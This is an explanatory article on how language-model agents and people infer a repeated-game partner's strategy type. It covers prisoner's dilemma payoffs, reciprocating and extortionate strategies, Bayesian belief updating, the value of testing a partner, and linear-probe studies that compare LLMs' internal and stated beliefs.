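# Inferring a partner's strategy type in repeated games with language-model agents

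## The repeated game, the partner types and the language-model player

Inferring a partner's strategy type means working out which rule produces the partner's moves in a repeated game, based on the moves made so far. Since about 2023, researchers have given this problem to language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read a description of a situation and choose an action.

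Suppose a language-model agent and its partner can each cooperate or defect in every round, and both have cooperated for five rounds. If the partner cooperates whatever happens, the agent can earn more in every remaining round by defecting. If the partner answers defection with defection, defecting may lose the agent more than it gains. Both types of partner would have cooperated in all five rounds, so they are *observationally equivalent* on this history, but the agent's best sixth move depends on which type it faces.

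### The game

The game in question is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time, neither seeing the other's choice, and receive points as follows, the agent's first:

| | Partner cooperates (C) | Partner defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates (C)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects (D)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label these payoffs T = 5 (the temptation to defect), R = 3 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 1 (the punishment for mutual defection) and S = 0 (the "sucker's" payoff). In a single round, defection is always better because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

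Repetition changes the calculation because a partner can respond in later rounds to what the agent does now. Future rounds matter more when the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the current one, is higher. At 70%, a game lasts about 3.3 rounds on average. Some experimenters instead announce a fixed number of rounds, which makes defection the better choice in the last round against any partner.

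### Five simple partners

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) matched a language model with five fixed partners. The table shows how each partner would respond to an agent that defects only in the third round (C, C, D, C, C).

| Partner type | Rule | Partner's moves | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
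| Unconditional cooperator (ALLC) | Cooperate in every round | C C C C C | 17 | 12 |
| Constant defector (ALLD) | Defect in every round | D D D D D | 1 | 21 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | Cooperate first, then copy the agent's previous move | C C C D C | 14 | 14 |
| Grim trigger (GRIM) | Cooperate until the agent defects once, then defect for ever | C C C D D | 11 | 16 |
| RANDOM | Toss a fair coin each round | for example C D D C D | 7 | 17 |

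Tit-for-tat is the standard reciprocator, a partner that cooperates if the agent does and defects if it does not. Grim trigger also rewards cooperation, but once the agent defects, it defects for the rest of the game. The constant defector is the simplest exploiter, a partner that profits from the agent's cooperation. RANDOM chooses its moves by coin flip, so it has no other disposition to discover. These rules have some basis in human behaviour. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) used them and a few variants because earlier studies had found that they covered more than 75% of the human play sampled.

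The agent's *best response*, the play that earns it the most, depends on the partner's type. With a 70% continuation probability, steady cooperation with ALLC, TFT or GRIM is worth 3 / (1 − 0.7) = 10 points on average. Steady defection is worth 5 / 0.3 ≈ 16.7 against ALLC, but only 5 + 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 7.3 against TFT or GRIM, because every round after the first yields 1 point. Against TFT, the agent can also alternate between defection and cooperation, which is worth about 9.8. Cooperation is therefore the best response to TFT by a small margin, and would no longer be if the continuation probability were below two thirds. Against ALLD and RANDOM, whose moves do not depend on the agent's, defection is best however long the game lasts.

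### Extortionate and generous strategies

Each of these five rules depends only on the outcome of the previous round. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, describe such a strategy by four probabilities of cooperating: after both players cooperated, after only the strategist cooperated, after only the other player cooperated, and after both defected. In this notation ALLC is (1, 1, 1, 1), tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and grim trigger is (1, 0, 0, 0). The probabilities can also be fractions, and Press and Dyson showed that certain fractional values let one player dictate how the two players' long-run scores relate to each other.

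When two such strategies meet, the four outcomes settle into long-run frequencies, and each player's average score is the payoffs weighted by those frequencies. In their proof, Press and Dyson express any linear combination of the two scores through a determinant, a number computed from a square table. One column of the table, (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄), contains only the strategist's own probabilities, and another contains the corresponding combination of the payoffs. If the strategist makes these two columns proportional, the determinant is zero and the linear relation between the scores holds whatever the partner does. Strategies that do this are called *zero-determinant strategies*.

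An extortionate strategy uses this freedom to claim a multiple of the partner's gains above the mutual-defection payoff:

strategist's score − 1 = χ × (partner's score − 1), with χ greater than 1.

Press and Dyson's example uses an extortion factor χ of 3. Over the four outcomes, the strategist's payoffs minus 1 are (2, −1, 4, 0), and the partner's are (2, 4, −1, 0). Subtracting three times the partner's list from the strategist's gives (−4, −13, 7, 0). Dividing by 26 makes the entries small enough to give valid probabilities, and adding 1 to the first two yields the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). Against a partner who always cooperates, this strategy cooperates in about 7 of every 11 rounds and averages 3.73 points to the partner's 1.91.

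An agent facing the extortioner cannot improve on 1.91 by defecting, because any reduction in its cooperation lowers both scores. An agent that maximizes only its own score should therefore keep cooperating with an extortioner but defect against a constant defector, so the label "exploiter" covers partners with opposite best responses. The agent might still refuse to cooperate in case the extortioner relents, but Press and Dyson point out that this is futile if the extortioner's strategy is fixed.

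Generous strategies also impose a linear rule, but one that favours the partner. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, identified them as zero-determinant strategies that forgive defecting opponents, and found that they dominate in evolving populations, where extortion fails. The rule's reference point is the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3, and when scores fall below 3, the generous player's score falls further than the partner's.

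Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, put two strategies of each kind into practice. Their cooperation probabilities, with the strategist's own previous move first, were:

| Strategy | First round | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 0 | 0.692 | 0 | 0.538 | 0 |
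| Mild extortion | 0 | 0.857 | 0 | 0.786 | 0 |
| Mild generosity | 1 | 1 | 0.077 | 1 | 0.154 |
| Strong generosity | 1 | 1 | 0.182 | 1 | 0.364 |

Strong extortion might respond to the agent's C, C, D, C, C with D, C, D, D, C, which leaves the agent with 7 points and the extortioner with 17. Strong generosity would respond to the same moves exactly as tit-for-tat would in 82% of games and as an unconditional cooperator would in the other 18%. A constant defector would average about 2.2 points a round against strong generosity, less than the 3 that steady cooperation would bring.

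### The same types in people

The division into cooperators, exploiters and reciprocators comes from research on human subjects. In *Experiments investigating cooperative types in humans*, Kurzban and Houser (2005) used public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pot. According to the review *When cooperation begets cooperation*, they classified players as strong free riders, conditional cooperators, or strong cooperators, who gave most of their endowment whatever the others gave. They concluded that their subjects were in "a stable, polymorphic equilibrium of types", a mixture in which several types persist. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, a study of people playing a spatial version of the prisoner's dilemma, supports a similar grouping. Its simulations fit the observed earnings when they included players who mostly cooperated,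 players who mostly defected and conditional cooperators, but not when they included only one kind of player.

The types are less distinct outside the laboratory. *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives* found that many members had a usual type but departed from it from one order to the next, and it describes the types as probabilistic patterns instead of definitive classes. The type of a fixed program such as ALLD is easier to infer than any person's would be.

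Hilbe and colleagues' experiment later introduced extortion to the research on human players. Sixty biology students each played 60 rounds against a computer program running one of the four strategies above. The instructions did not mention the length of the game or the nature of the co-player. Steady cooperation would have earned the students the most in all four conditions, but they cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds against extortion, compared with 67.7% against generosity. The gap widened over time. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing generosity. Refusing to cooperate cost the students money but cost the extortionate programs more, so these programs earned more than their human partners but less than the generous programs.

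Hilbe and colleagues read this as costly punishment of unfairness, and more than half of the students said that equality had affected their decisions. But in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, where subjects knew they faced a computer and play went on for long enough, subjects learned to cooperate with both kinds of strategy at similar rates, and extortion scored higher than generosity. People may well resist an extortioner who could still change but give in to a machine that cannot. The human results are therefore a poor standard of correct play for an agent told only to maximise its points, though they do show that people treat different types of partner differently.

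People also try to extort one another, as D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) observed in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*. These attempts succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Elsewhere, the attempts made cooperation break down.

### How a language model plays

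A language model continues the text it is given. To have it play a game, experimenters write a prompt that contains the rules, the payoffs and a log of past moves, and ask for the next move in a format that a program can read. The program adds the model's move and the partner's move to the log and sends a new prompt. Because models sample their words partly at random, the same prompt can yield different moves, so researchers repeat each match many times. Fontana and colleagues ran each 100-round game 100 times in their tests of Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all long superseded.

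The model has no memory of the match beyond its prompt. In Das and Dube's set-up, the prompt gives the payoffs, a 70% chance of another round and the ten most recent pairs of moves. It mentions a "fixed opponent" but doesn't name the game or give the opponent's rule. It also leaves out whatever the model wrote in earlier rounds, so the model has to infer the partner's strategy again each round from the log of moves. The ten-round limit can also remove the decisive evidence. Against grim trigger, once the agent's first defection has dropped out of the log, the log shows only that the partner defects every time.

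Many experiments let the model write out its reasoning before it chooses a move. *Reasoning models* are trained to do this at length, while *instruction-tuned* models are trained mainly to follow requests and usually answer after a sentence or two. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared three reasoning models with two instruction-tuned models over 30 rounds against Hilbe and colleagues' four strategies. The prompt gave the exact number of rounds and both players' moves so far, and asked the model to maximise its total score. All five models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Das and Dube worked at a similar size, 14 billion parameters, and leave open whether much larger models behave the same way.

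A model can make a bad move because it misread the log rather than because it misjudged its partner. To check for this, Fontana and colleagues asked their models during play about the rules, past moves and running totals. Accuracy was mostly between 80 and 100%, but Llama 2 did much worse on the totals until the researchers wrote the sums into the prompt.

### Inference or a fixed stance

An agent can play this game without forming any view of its partner by following a *fixed stance*, one rule applied to everybody, such as always cooperating, always defecting or always mirroring the partner's last move. Jung and colleagues describe one such pattern in instruction-tuned models as "passive compliance", meaning that the models keep cooperating with partners who exploit them. Mirroring is harder to recognise as a fixed stance because a mirroring agent cooperates more with cooperative partners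 and so appears to tell partner types apart.

Written reasoning about the partner does not rule out a fixed stance either. Jung and colleagues reproduce a passage in which the reasoning model Qwen3-8B uses p for the probability that its partner cooperates. Cooperating then earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + 1, which is larger for every possible p, so the model defects. In a later round it estimates from the history that p is about one half, repeats the calculation and defects again. The estimate could not have changed the move, because defecting earns more whatever p is. The calculation omits the possibility that p depends on the agent's own behaviour, which is what distinguishes a reciprocator from a partner that cooperates at random with a fixed probability.

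In a quite different game that Das and Dube report, their model played against an unconditional cooperator. It cooperated for seven rounds, switched to defection in the eighth and defected in all 23 rounds that remained. An agent that gradually recognised its partner as harmless and then took advantage of it would play like this, but so would an agent that drifts into defection against everyone. A single record of moves therefore cannot show whether language models form and revise a view of each particular partner or apply one rule to all.

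## What a partner's moves can reveal about its type

A person, a simple program and a language model all face the same inference problem when they play a repeated game with an unknown partner. The player has a list of rules the partner might be following and must judge how well each one accounts for the record of moves. The result is a belief, which Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, define as a probability distribution over the hidden variables of a game, such as the opponent's strategy type. For example, a player might think it 60% likely that its partner plays tit-for-tat and 40% likely that it cooperates unconditionally.

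### Updating the belief after each move

Bayes' rule gives the change in belief that each new move justifies. It takes its simplest form when the player compares two types at a time and works with the logarithm of the odds between them:

log-odds of TFT over ALLC after a move = log-odds before it + log [ P(move | TFT) / P(move | ALLC) ]

P(move | TFT) is the probability that a tit-for-tat player would have made this move, given both players' earlier moves. Logarithms to base 2 measure the evidence in bits, and each bit doubles the odds. A move that both types were equally likely to make adds log 1 = 0, so it doesn't change the odds.

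A single move that contradicts a type's strategy doesn't rule that type out, because real players sometimes deviate from their strategies. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, estimated from laboratory play that people made the move their strategy prescribed 94% of the time. At that rate, a move that TFT prescribes and ALLC does not has a likelihood ratio of 0.94 / 0.06, or about 15.7, which is about 4 bits of evidence for TFT over ALLC. A move that fits TFT gives only 0.9 bits of evidence for TFT over RANDOM, because RANDOM would make the same move half the time.

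Suppose the agent plays C, C, D, C, C and the partner answers as tit-for-tat would. The running totals, in bits in favour of TFT, are:

| Round | Agent | Partner | TFT over ALLC | TFT over GRIM | TFT over ALLD | TFT over RANDOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | C | C | 0 | 0 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | D | C | 0 | 0 | 11.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | C | D | 4.0 | 0 | 11.9 | 3.6 |
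| 5 | C | C | 4.0 | 4.0 | 15.9 | 4.6 |

An agent that starts with a 20% probability on each of the five types would put about 32% on each of TFT, ALLC and GRIM after three rounds, and 85% on TFT after five. Most of that change comes from two of the partner's moves. Its defection in round 4 counts against ALLC, and its return to cooperation in round 5 counts against GRIM. Both moves are informative only because the agent defected in round 3.

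### Types that look alike

The types an agent can tell apart therefore depend on its own play. The next table lists the moves of four error-free partners against three ways of playing.

| Agent's moves | ALLC | TFT | GRIM | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C C C C C | C C C C C | C C C C C | C C C C C | D D D D D |
| D D D D D | C C C C C | C D D D D | C D D D D | D D D D D |
| D C C C C | C C C C C | C D C C C | C D D D D | D D D D D |

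An agent that always cooperates can recognise ALLD at once, but it can never tell ALLC, TFT and GRIM apart. An agent that always defects can recognise ALLC, but it cannot tell TFT from GRIM, and only the first move distinguishes either of them from ALLD. Once that move drops out of the log, as it does after ten rounds in the experiments of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, the log shows only defections for all three. The reasoning model in those experiments increasingly mistook TFT for ALLD as mutual defections accumulated. An agent that defects once and then cooperates can tell all four types apart by the third round.

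Some of these confusions are harmless. An agent should cooperate with both TFT and an untriggered GRIM, so it loses nothing by confusing them under mutual cooperation as long as it keeps cooperating. It should defect against both a triggered GRIM and ALLD, so confusing those two is also harmless. The harmful confusions are between ALLC and either TFT or GRIM during mutual cooperation, and between TFT and either ALLD or a triggered GRIM during mutual defection.

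Extortionate strategies are a harder case. Press and Dyson's example never cooperates after mutual defection, so an agent that keeps defecting cannot tell it from ALLD, although the agent's best response to the extortioner is to cooperate. Cooperating once may not distinguish them either, because the extortioner answers a lone cooperative move with cooperation only 27% of the time (7/26). Each unanswered attempt raises the odds of ALLD over the extortioner by a factor of 26/19, less than half a bit of evidence, but a single cooperative reply would rule out an error-free ALLD.

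### Testing a partner that has always cooperated

A test loses the agent points, but the payoffs can be used to calculate whether the test is worth the loss. The figures below use the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 70% chance of another round. They are expected totals from the moment the agent chooses, and they assume a partner that has cooperated so far and makes no errors.

Against TFT, constant cooperation is worth 10, as before. If the agent defects once and then returns to cooperation, it earns 5 in the first round and 0 in the second, when the partner retaliates. From the third round both cooperate, which adds 0.49 × 10 = 4.9, for a total of 9.9. A single defection therefore lowers the agent's total by only 0.1 if the agent cooperates again in the next round.

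GRIM allows no repair. Once the agent has defected, the most it can earn is the 7.33 that constant defection brings.

Because the players move simultaneously, an agent that defects in the first round to test its partner can't act on the partner's response until the third. The partner chooses its first move without seeing the defection, so it can respond only in the second round, and the agent must choose its own second move before it sees that response. The chance that the game reaches the third round is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%.

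The agent can spend the waiting round in two ways:

- **Immediate repair.** It defects, then cooperates. If the partner cooperated in round 2, the agent takes it for ALLC and defects from then on. If not, the agent goes on cooperating, and gives up only if the partner has still not forgiven it in round 3.
- **Delayed repair.** It defects twice. If the partner cooperated in round 2, the agent keeps defecting. If not, it cooperates in round 3 and defects in round 4 while it waits for the reply. It returns to cooperation only if the partner cooperated in round 4.

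| Plan | Against ALLC | Against TFT | Against GRIM | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Defect throughout | 16.67 | 7.33 | 7.33 | 10.44 |
| Test with immediate repair | 15.27 | 9.90 | 6.14 | 10.44 |
| Test with delayed repair | 16.67 | 9.10 | 6.84 | 10.87 |

Using the partner's reply adds about 0.4 points on average, as the last two rows show. Defecting throughout and testing with delayed repair begin with the same two moves, but only the second plan uses the reply.

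Whether a test is worthwhile depends heavily on the odds of each type, however. If the partner could only be ALLC or TFT, testing with immediate repair would be worthwhile once the probability of ALLC exceeded about 2%, because the agent would gain 5.27 points against ALLC and lose only 0.1 against TFT. If the partner could only be ALLC or GRIM, defecting would be worthwhile only if the probability of ALLC were above 29%. Learning the partner's type would also be useless in that case, since the agent should keep defecting against either type after its first defection. An agent with a cooperative partner therefore risks little by testing it if the partner is a forgiving reciprocator, and should be cautious because the partner might never forgive.

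### Testing a partner that keeps defecting

After a run of mutual defection, the agent can test its partner by cooperating. If the agent keeps defecting, it can expect 1 / 0.3 = 3.33 points whatever the partner's type. If it cooperates twice in a row, a tit-for-tat partner defects in the first of these rounds, which gives the agent 0, and cooperates from the second round on, which gives an expected 0.7 × 10 = 7. ALLD defects in both rounds, so the agent forgoes 1 point in the first and an expected 0.7 in the second, or 1.7 in total.

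The gain against tit-for-tat (TFT) is 7 − 3.33 = 3.67. The two cooperative moves have a positive expected gain if the probability that the partner is TFT is above 1.7 / (1.7 + 3.67), or about 0.32. One cooperative move is not enough to restore cooperation, because the partner replies to it in the same round as the agent's next move. If the agent defects again in that round, TFT will retaliate in the following one.

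A more suspicious agent can still defect in the waiting round and restore cooperation afterwards. Against TFT, it then earns 0, 5 and 0 before mutual cooperation begins, for an expected total of 6.93. Against ALLD, it loses only 1 point, from its single cooperative move. This test is worthwhile once the probability of TFT is above about 0.22. It relies on the partner playing exact tit-for-tat, since a less forgiving reciprocator might not resume cooperating after the second defection.

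An agent that looks only at the next round would never choose an informative move in order to learn its partner's type. It would defect against a cooperative partner because defecting looks attractive whatever the partner's type, and it would not cooperate with a defector because that always looks like a loss.

### Reasoning with a list of types

Computer scientists call this approach type-based reasoning, which Albrecht and Stone describe in their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017). Each type is a complete model of behaviour that takes the history so far and returns a probability for every possible next move. The agent starts with a prior belief over the types, updates it after each observed move, and passes the belief and the types to a planning procedure that looks for the best action. The types can come from an expert, from earlier interactions or from an automatic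 analysis of the task.

An agent that starts with the right list of types can often identify its partner's type after a few observations, whereas one that builds a model from nothing may need many. However, starting with a list makes the agent dependent on its initial assumptions. Albrecht and Stone cite experiments in which the prior had a lasting effect on how much the agent earned. The tests above suggest one reason. An agent that begins with enough weight on GRIM will never defect, so it will never see the evidence that its partner is ALLC.

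The survey also covers methods that choose actions partly for what they reveal about the partner. An agent can explore by occasionally making a random move, but this ignores the risk that the move will worsen the partner's behaviour, as any exploratory defection does with GRIM. More careful planners consider what replies each action might bring, how those replies would change the agent's beliefs, and what the agent would then do. This soon requires a lot of computation. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier proposed a shortcut that considers one change of belief and then holds the belief constant, which would capture part of the value of tests like those above.

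Extortionate and generous strategies are harder to include in a short list of types, because their probabilities of cooperating can take any value. Albrecht and Stone describe one solution, which is to keep a finite set of types, give each type adjustable parameters, and estimate the type and its parameters together. To identify an extortioner, an agent would then have to learn its four probabilities of cooperating as well as its type, which takes many more rounds than recognising a deterministic rule.

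### What the theory of learning guarantees

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who start an infinitely repeated game with subjective beliefs about their opponents' strategies and maximise their own payoffs. They proved that if those beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually chosen, Bayesian updating eventually lets the players predict future play accurately, and their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium.

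A player's beliefs are "compatible" here if every event with positive probability in the real game also has positive probability under those beliefs. Game theorists call this absolute continuity, or informally a "grain of truth". The condition holds when the partner is a fixed program and its rule is on the agent's list with some positive probability, however small.

The guarantee covers only the moves that will actually be made. An agent that wrongly believes its ALLC partner is playing GRIM will cooperate in every round and predict every move correctly. The partner's moves will never contradict this belief, yet with a 70% continuation probability the agent forgoes 6.67 points. Perfect prediction does not require any knowledge of what the partner would do if the agent played differently, but the best response depends on that. Albrecht and Stone cite later work on a related problem, in which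 players who start with different priors may settle into a *subjective equilibrium*, where their play fits their beliefs without being a Nash equilibrium.

The guarantee weakens further when both players are learning. A learning partner acts on its own beliefs about the agent, so it may play a strategy to which the agent gave no probability. The online essay *fixed points in mortal population games* describes the grain-of-truth requirement as very strict and notes that learning fails without it. Foster and Young (2001), in *Impossibility of predicting*, showed that in some very simple games where players are unsure of each other's payoffs, rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately. Experiments with fixed partners avoid this difficulty, so success in them would not show that two adaptive agents can learn to predict each other.

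Other procedures are simpler for the player than a full Bayesian calculation. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, each player holds a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, frequently tests it against recent moves and adopts a new one when the test fails. This is closer to how a person might describe working out a partner's habits. But like the Bayesian calculation, it can't distinguish tit-for-tat from ALLD after a long run of mutual defection, because the hypothesis "ALLD" passes every test in both cases.

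### When the true type is not on the list

Strict Bayesian updating fails if the partner makes a move that every listed type rules out, because the probability of every type falls to zero. Allowing for errors prevents this, and the belief then shifts to the listed type that explains the partner's moves with the fewest errors.

Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row, illustrates the result. If the agent defects for five rounds, this partner plays C, C, D, D, D. An agent whose list contains only ALLC, TFT, GRIM and ALLD has to treat at least one of those moves as an error. With equal priors and the 6% error rate used earlier, it assigns a probability of about 48% each to TFT and GRIM, which both predict every move except the cooperation in round 2. These beliefs forecast the partner's moves well if the agent keeps defecting.

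It is a poor guide to action. The agent could earn (5 + 0.7 × 3) / 0.51 = 13.92 points by alternating between defection and cooperation, which never provokes tit-for-two-tats, but alternating is not the best response to any of the four listed types. If the partner forgives the agent's first defection, the agent might instead conclude that it faces ALLC and defect throughout, expecting 16.67 points but receiving 10.13.

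When a partner's true type is missing from the agent's list, the effect on the agent's performance depends on how similar the nearest listed type is. Albrecht and Stone report that an agent developed by Barrett and colleagues for a pursuit game on a grid performed well without the true types, provided that it knew sufficiently similar ones. Rovatsos and colleagues instead had the agent add a new type, up to a fixed number, when no known type matched. In the prisoner's dilemma, two types can make mostly similar moves but differ in the one reply that determines the best response, so any comparison of types has to include how they respond to defection.

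### What people believe about their partners

Experiments on people show how players make this inference without being given a list of types. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel had 302 subjects play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. In half the sessions each game lasted exactly eight rounds, and in the others every round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. After four games, the experimenters began asking subjects in each round how likely the other player was to cooperate, and paid them for accuracy.

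The stated probabilities were close to actual behaviour on average, and they responded to evidence. Subjects who cooperated in the first round and met a defection lowered their estimate by more than 40 percentage points. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, subjects put the chance of cooperation in round 8 below 60% if they knew it was the last round, and above 95% if the game might continue. The same moves supported different beliefs because different types were plausible in the two games. In the fixed-length game, just over half of the play fitted strategies that follow GRIM up to a chosen round near the end and then defect. Until that round, such a partner looks the same as ALLC, TFT and GRIM. This is a reason for caution in experiments that tell a language model how many rounds it will play.

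Aoyagi and colleagues used Bayes' rule to work backwards from these round-by-round answers to subjects' beliefs about strategies. In their illustration, a subject considers only ALLD, ALLC and GRIM, and gives a 60% chance of cooperation in round 1, so ALLD must have a probability of 40%. The subject then defects, the partner cooperates, and the subject puts the chance of cooperation in round 2 at 10%. Only ALLC would still cooperate, so it must have had 10% of the remaining 60%, or 6%, which leaves 54% for GRIM. The calculation works only because the subject defected. After mutual cooperation, ALLC and GRIM would both cooperate in round 2, so the second answer could not be used to divide the 60% between them.

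In their published article, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) conclude that people's beliefs capture the kinds of strategy used in each game and vary considerably between people, and that people's choice of strategy makes sense given those beliefs. Distinctions between similar strategies are less reliable. In the working paper's estimates for the open-ended game, TFT accounted for 36% of play and GRIM for 18%, but subjects on average gave TFT a probability of 14% and GRIM 32%. They were roughly right about how many partners were reciprocators but underestimated how forgiving those partners were. Few histories separate the two strategies, so subjects had little chance to correct the mistake. The researchers also had difficulty telling them apart. When they assigned each subject to a single strategy, TFT's share rose to 59% and GRIM's fell to 9%.

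Beliefs also varied with the subject's own strategy. Those who played GRIM thought that 80% of others did too, and Aoyagi and colleagues estimated that constant defectors expected everyone else to defect constantly. The estimate for constant defectors comes from only about a tenth of the subjects and is hard to reconcile with what they saw, since more than 80% of players cooperated in the first round. But after that round, a constant defector sees almost only defection, including from reciprocators who would have cooperated with someone else.

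These proportions also affect whether a test is worthwhile. Among the subjects estimated to play ALLC, TFT or GRIM, about 17% played ALLC, 55% TFT and 28% GRIM. At those odds, with the payoffs and 70% continuation probability used above, testing with immediate or delayed repair would be worth about 9.8 points, slightly less than the 10 from constant cooperation. An agent that expected its partner to play like these people would therefore do better to keep cooperating without learning its partner's type.

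In *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gill and Rosokha (2024) asked subjects about their beliefs directly instead of inferring them from individual rounds. The 394 subjects chose one of ten strategies before each of 25 games and, in the first and last games, stated how likely others were to choose each strategy. These beliefs strongly predicted cooperation and became more accurate with experience, and most subjects chose strategies that did well given what they believed. Gill and Rosokha (2026) reanalysed the data in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games* and point out that the same choice can rest on different beliefs. One subject may always defect because she expects others to choose their strategies at random, and another because she expects them always to defect. The experimenters could tell the two apart only because they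 asked about beliefs as well as recording choices.

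## What the agent believes about its partner, and whether it acts on it

Researchers can ask a language model about its beliefs, as Gill and Rosokha asked their subjects. If the model is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download it and inspect its calculations, they can also search those calculations for information about the partner as the model chooses a move. Sobotka and colleagues did both with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B (sizes in billions of parameters), and compared the results with the models' play.

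They describe two places where an agent can go wrong. The *observation-belief gap* is the difference between the truth about the partner and what the agent infers from the partner's moves. The *belief-action gap* is the difference between the move the agent's belief supports and the move it makes. An agent with a large belief-action gap could play badly even against a partner it had identified correctly.

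### Partners with fixed odds

In this study's repeated games, both players choose between actions A and B, and the payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 10. The partner is *memoryless*, meaning it plays A with the same probability in every round, whatever the agent does. RANDOM is one such partner.

Against a memoryless partner in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent should always defect, so it gains nothing from knowing how likely the partner is to cooperate. With other payoffs, the partner's probabilities can matter. Suppose the agent receives 8 points if both play A, 6 if both play B, 2 if it alone plays A and 3 if it alone plays B. It should then play A if the partner plays A more than 44% of the time, and B otherwise.

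The standard prompt contained the payoffs, the moves of every earlier round, and an instruction to reply with a single letter and no explanation. Sobotka and colleagues generated these histories of up to 30 rounds from random odds for both players, so the model had not chosen the moves recorded as its own.

### Reading a belief with a linear probe

A language model divides its prompt into short pieces of text called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of thousands of numbers called the *hidden state*. The last token's hidden state matters most here because the model computes its next word from it, and in these games that word is the letter A or B.

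A *linear probe* is a small formula that estimates some fact from those numbers. Sobotka and colleagues built theirs as follows:

1. They ran 4,000 games and saved the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, along with the fact they wanted to estimate, such as the partner's true probability of playing A.
2. They used 65% of the games to fit the formula belief = softmax(W·h + b). Here h is the hidden state, W is a table of weights and b is a set of constants. The softmax function turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. Fitting changes only W and b and leaves the language model as it was.
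3. They used another 15% of the games to choose settings, such as which layer to read.
4. They tested the finished probe on the remaining 800 games.

The probe's output is the model's *internal belief*. To get the *stated belief*, the researchers added a question to the end of the same prompt. When they asked how likely the partner was to take each action, the model wrote out the probabilities. When they asked which of two types the partner was, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers.

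The probe is linear mainly because the hidden state also contains the raw moves, and a more complicated formula might have worked out the answer from them by itself. As a check, Sobotka and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula directly to the payoffs and moves, without the language model. This formula estimated the partner's odds almost as well as the probe did, since that takes little more than counting. But only the probe identified the partner's type better than chance. The language model must therefore have done some of the comparing of moves with candidate types.

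### Internal beliefs are more accurate than stated ones

The researchers measured error in beliefs about the partner's odds by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With two actions, this is the error in the probability of A, so a model that believes the probability is 50% when it is 63% has an error of 0.13. Internal beliefs were significantly closer to the truth than stated beliefs on this measure. They were also more accurate on a separate task in which the model had to work out a game's Nash equilibrium before any moves.

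The comparison slightly favours the probe, because it is trained on games with correct answers and can learn to correct a consistent exaggeration, while a model answering a question is given no correct answers. But training cannot explain the whole difference, since the formula fitted to the raw moves had the same training and failed to identify types.

The result also held when Sobotka and colleagues changed the action labels, and when they presented the game as a series of decisions by the head of a company. They also tested versions of Qwen3 without instruction tuning, the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Internal beliefs were still more accurate than reported ones in most cases, so instruction tuning is not the main cause of the inaccurate reports.

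Other evidence suggests that stated beliefs can be inaccurate. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters play small card and board games and asked them about the opponent's hidden cards or position. They compared the answers with what Bayes' rule would give if the opponent played an equilibrium strategy. The models' average error was between 0.25 and 0.29, higher than the 0.17 to 0.23 for a player who never changed its initial belief.

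### Identifying a type in one, two or three steps

An agent can know how often its partner plays A without knowing the partner's type. Sobotka and colleagues therefore told the models that the partner was one of two types, and varied how much work it took to tell them apart. The examples below come from their prompts, except for the odds in the last row, which are calculated from the payoffs given there.

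| Task | How the types differ | Example: probability of A | Accuracy of internal beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Each type has its own odds, which the prompt gives | 0.28 or 0.63 | Above 0.75 for the larger models |
| Two steps | Each type has separate odds for "blue" and "red" rounds | 0.50 blue and 0.82 red, or 0.80 blue and 0.05 red | Below 0.65 |
| Three steps | Each type has its own payoffs, from which the model must derive the odds | 0.51 or 0.70 | Similar or lower, sometimes close to chance (0.50) |

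The three-step task requires some game theory. Each type plays the mixture of A and B that it would use in a Nash equilibrium of its own game. In the example, the first type's payoffs give the agent 3.7 points if both play A, 9.1 if only the agent does, 8.5 if only the partner does and 4.2 if neither does. In equilibrium, the partner plays A with the probability q that makes the agent's two actions equally good:

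3.7q + 9.1(1 − q) = 8.5q + 4.2(1 − q), so q = 4.9 / 9.7 ≈ 0.51.

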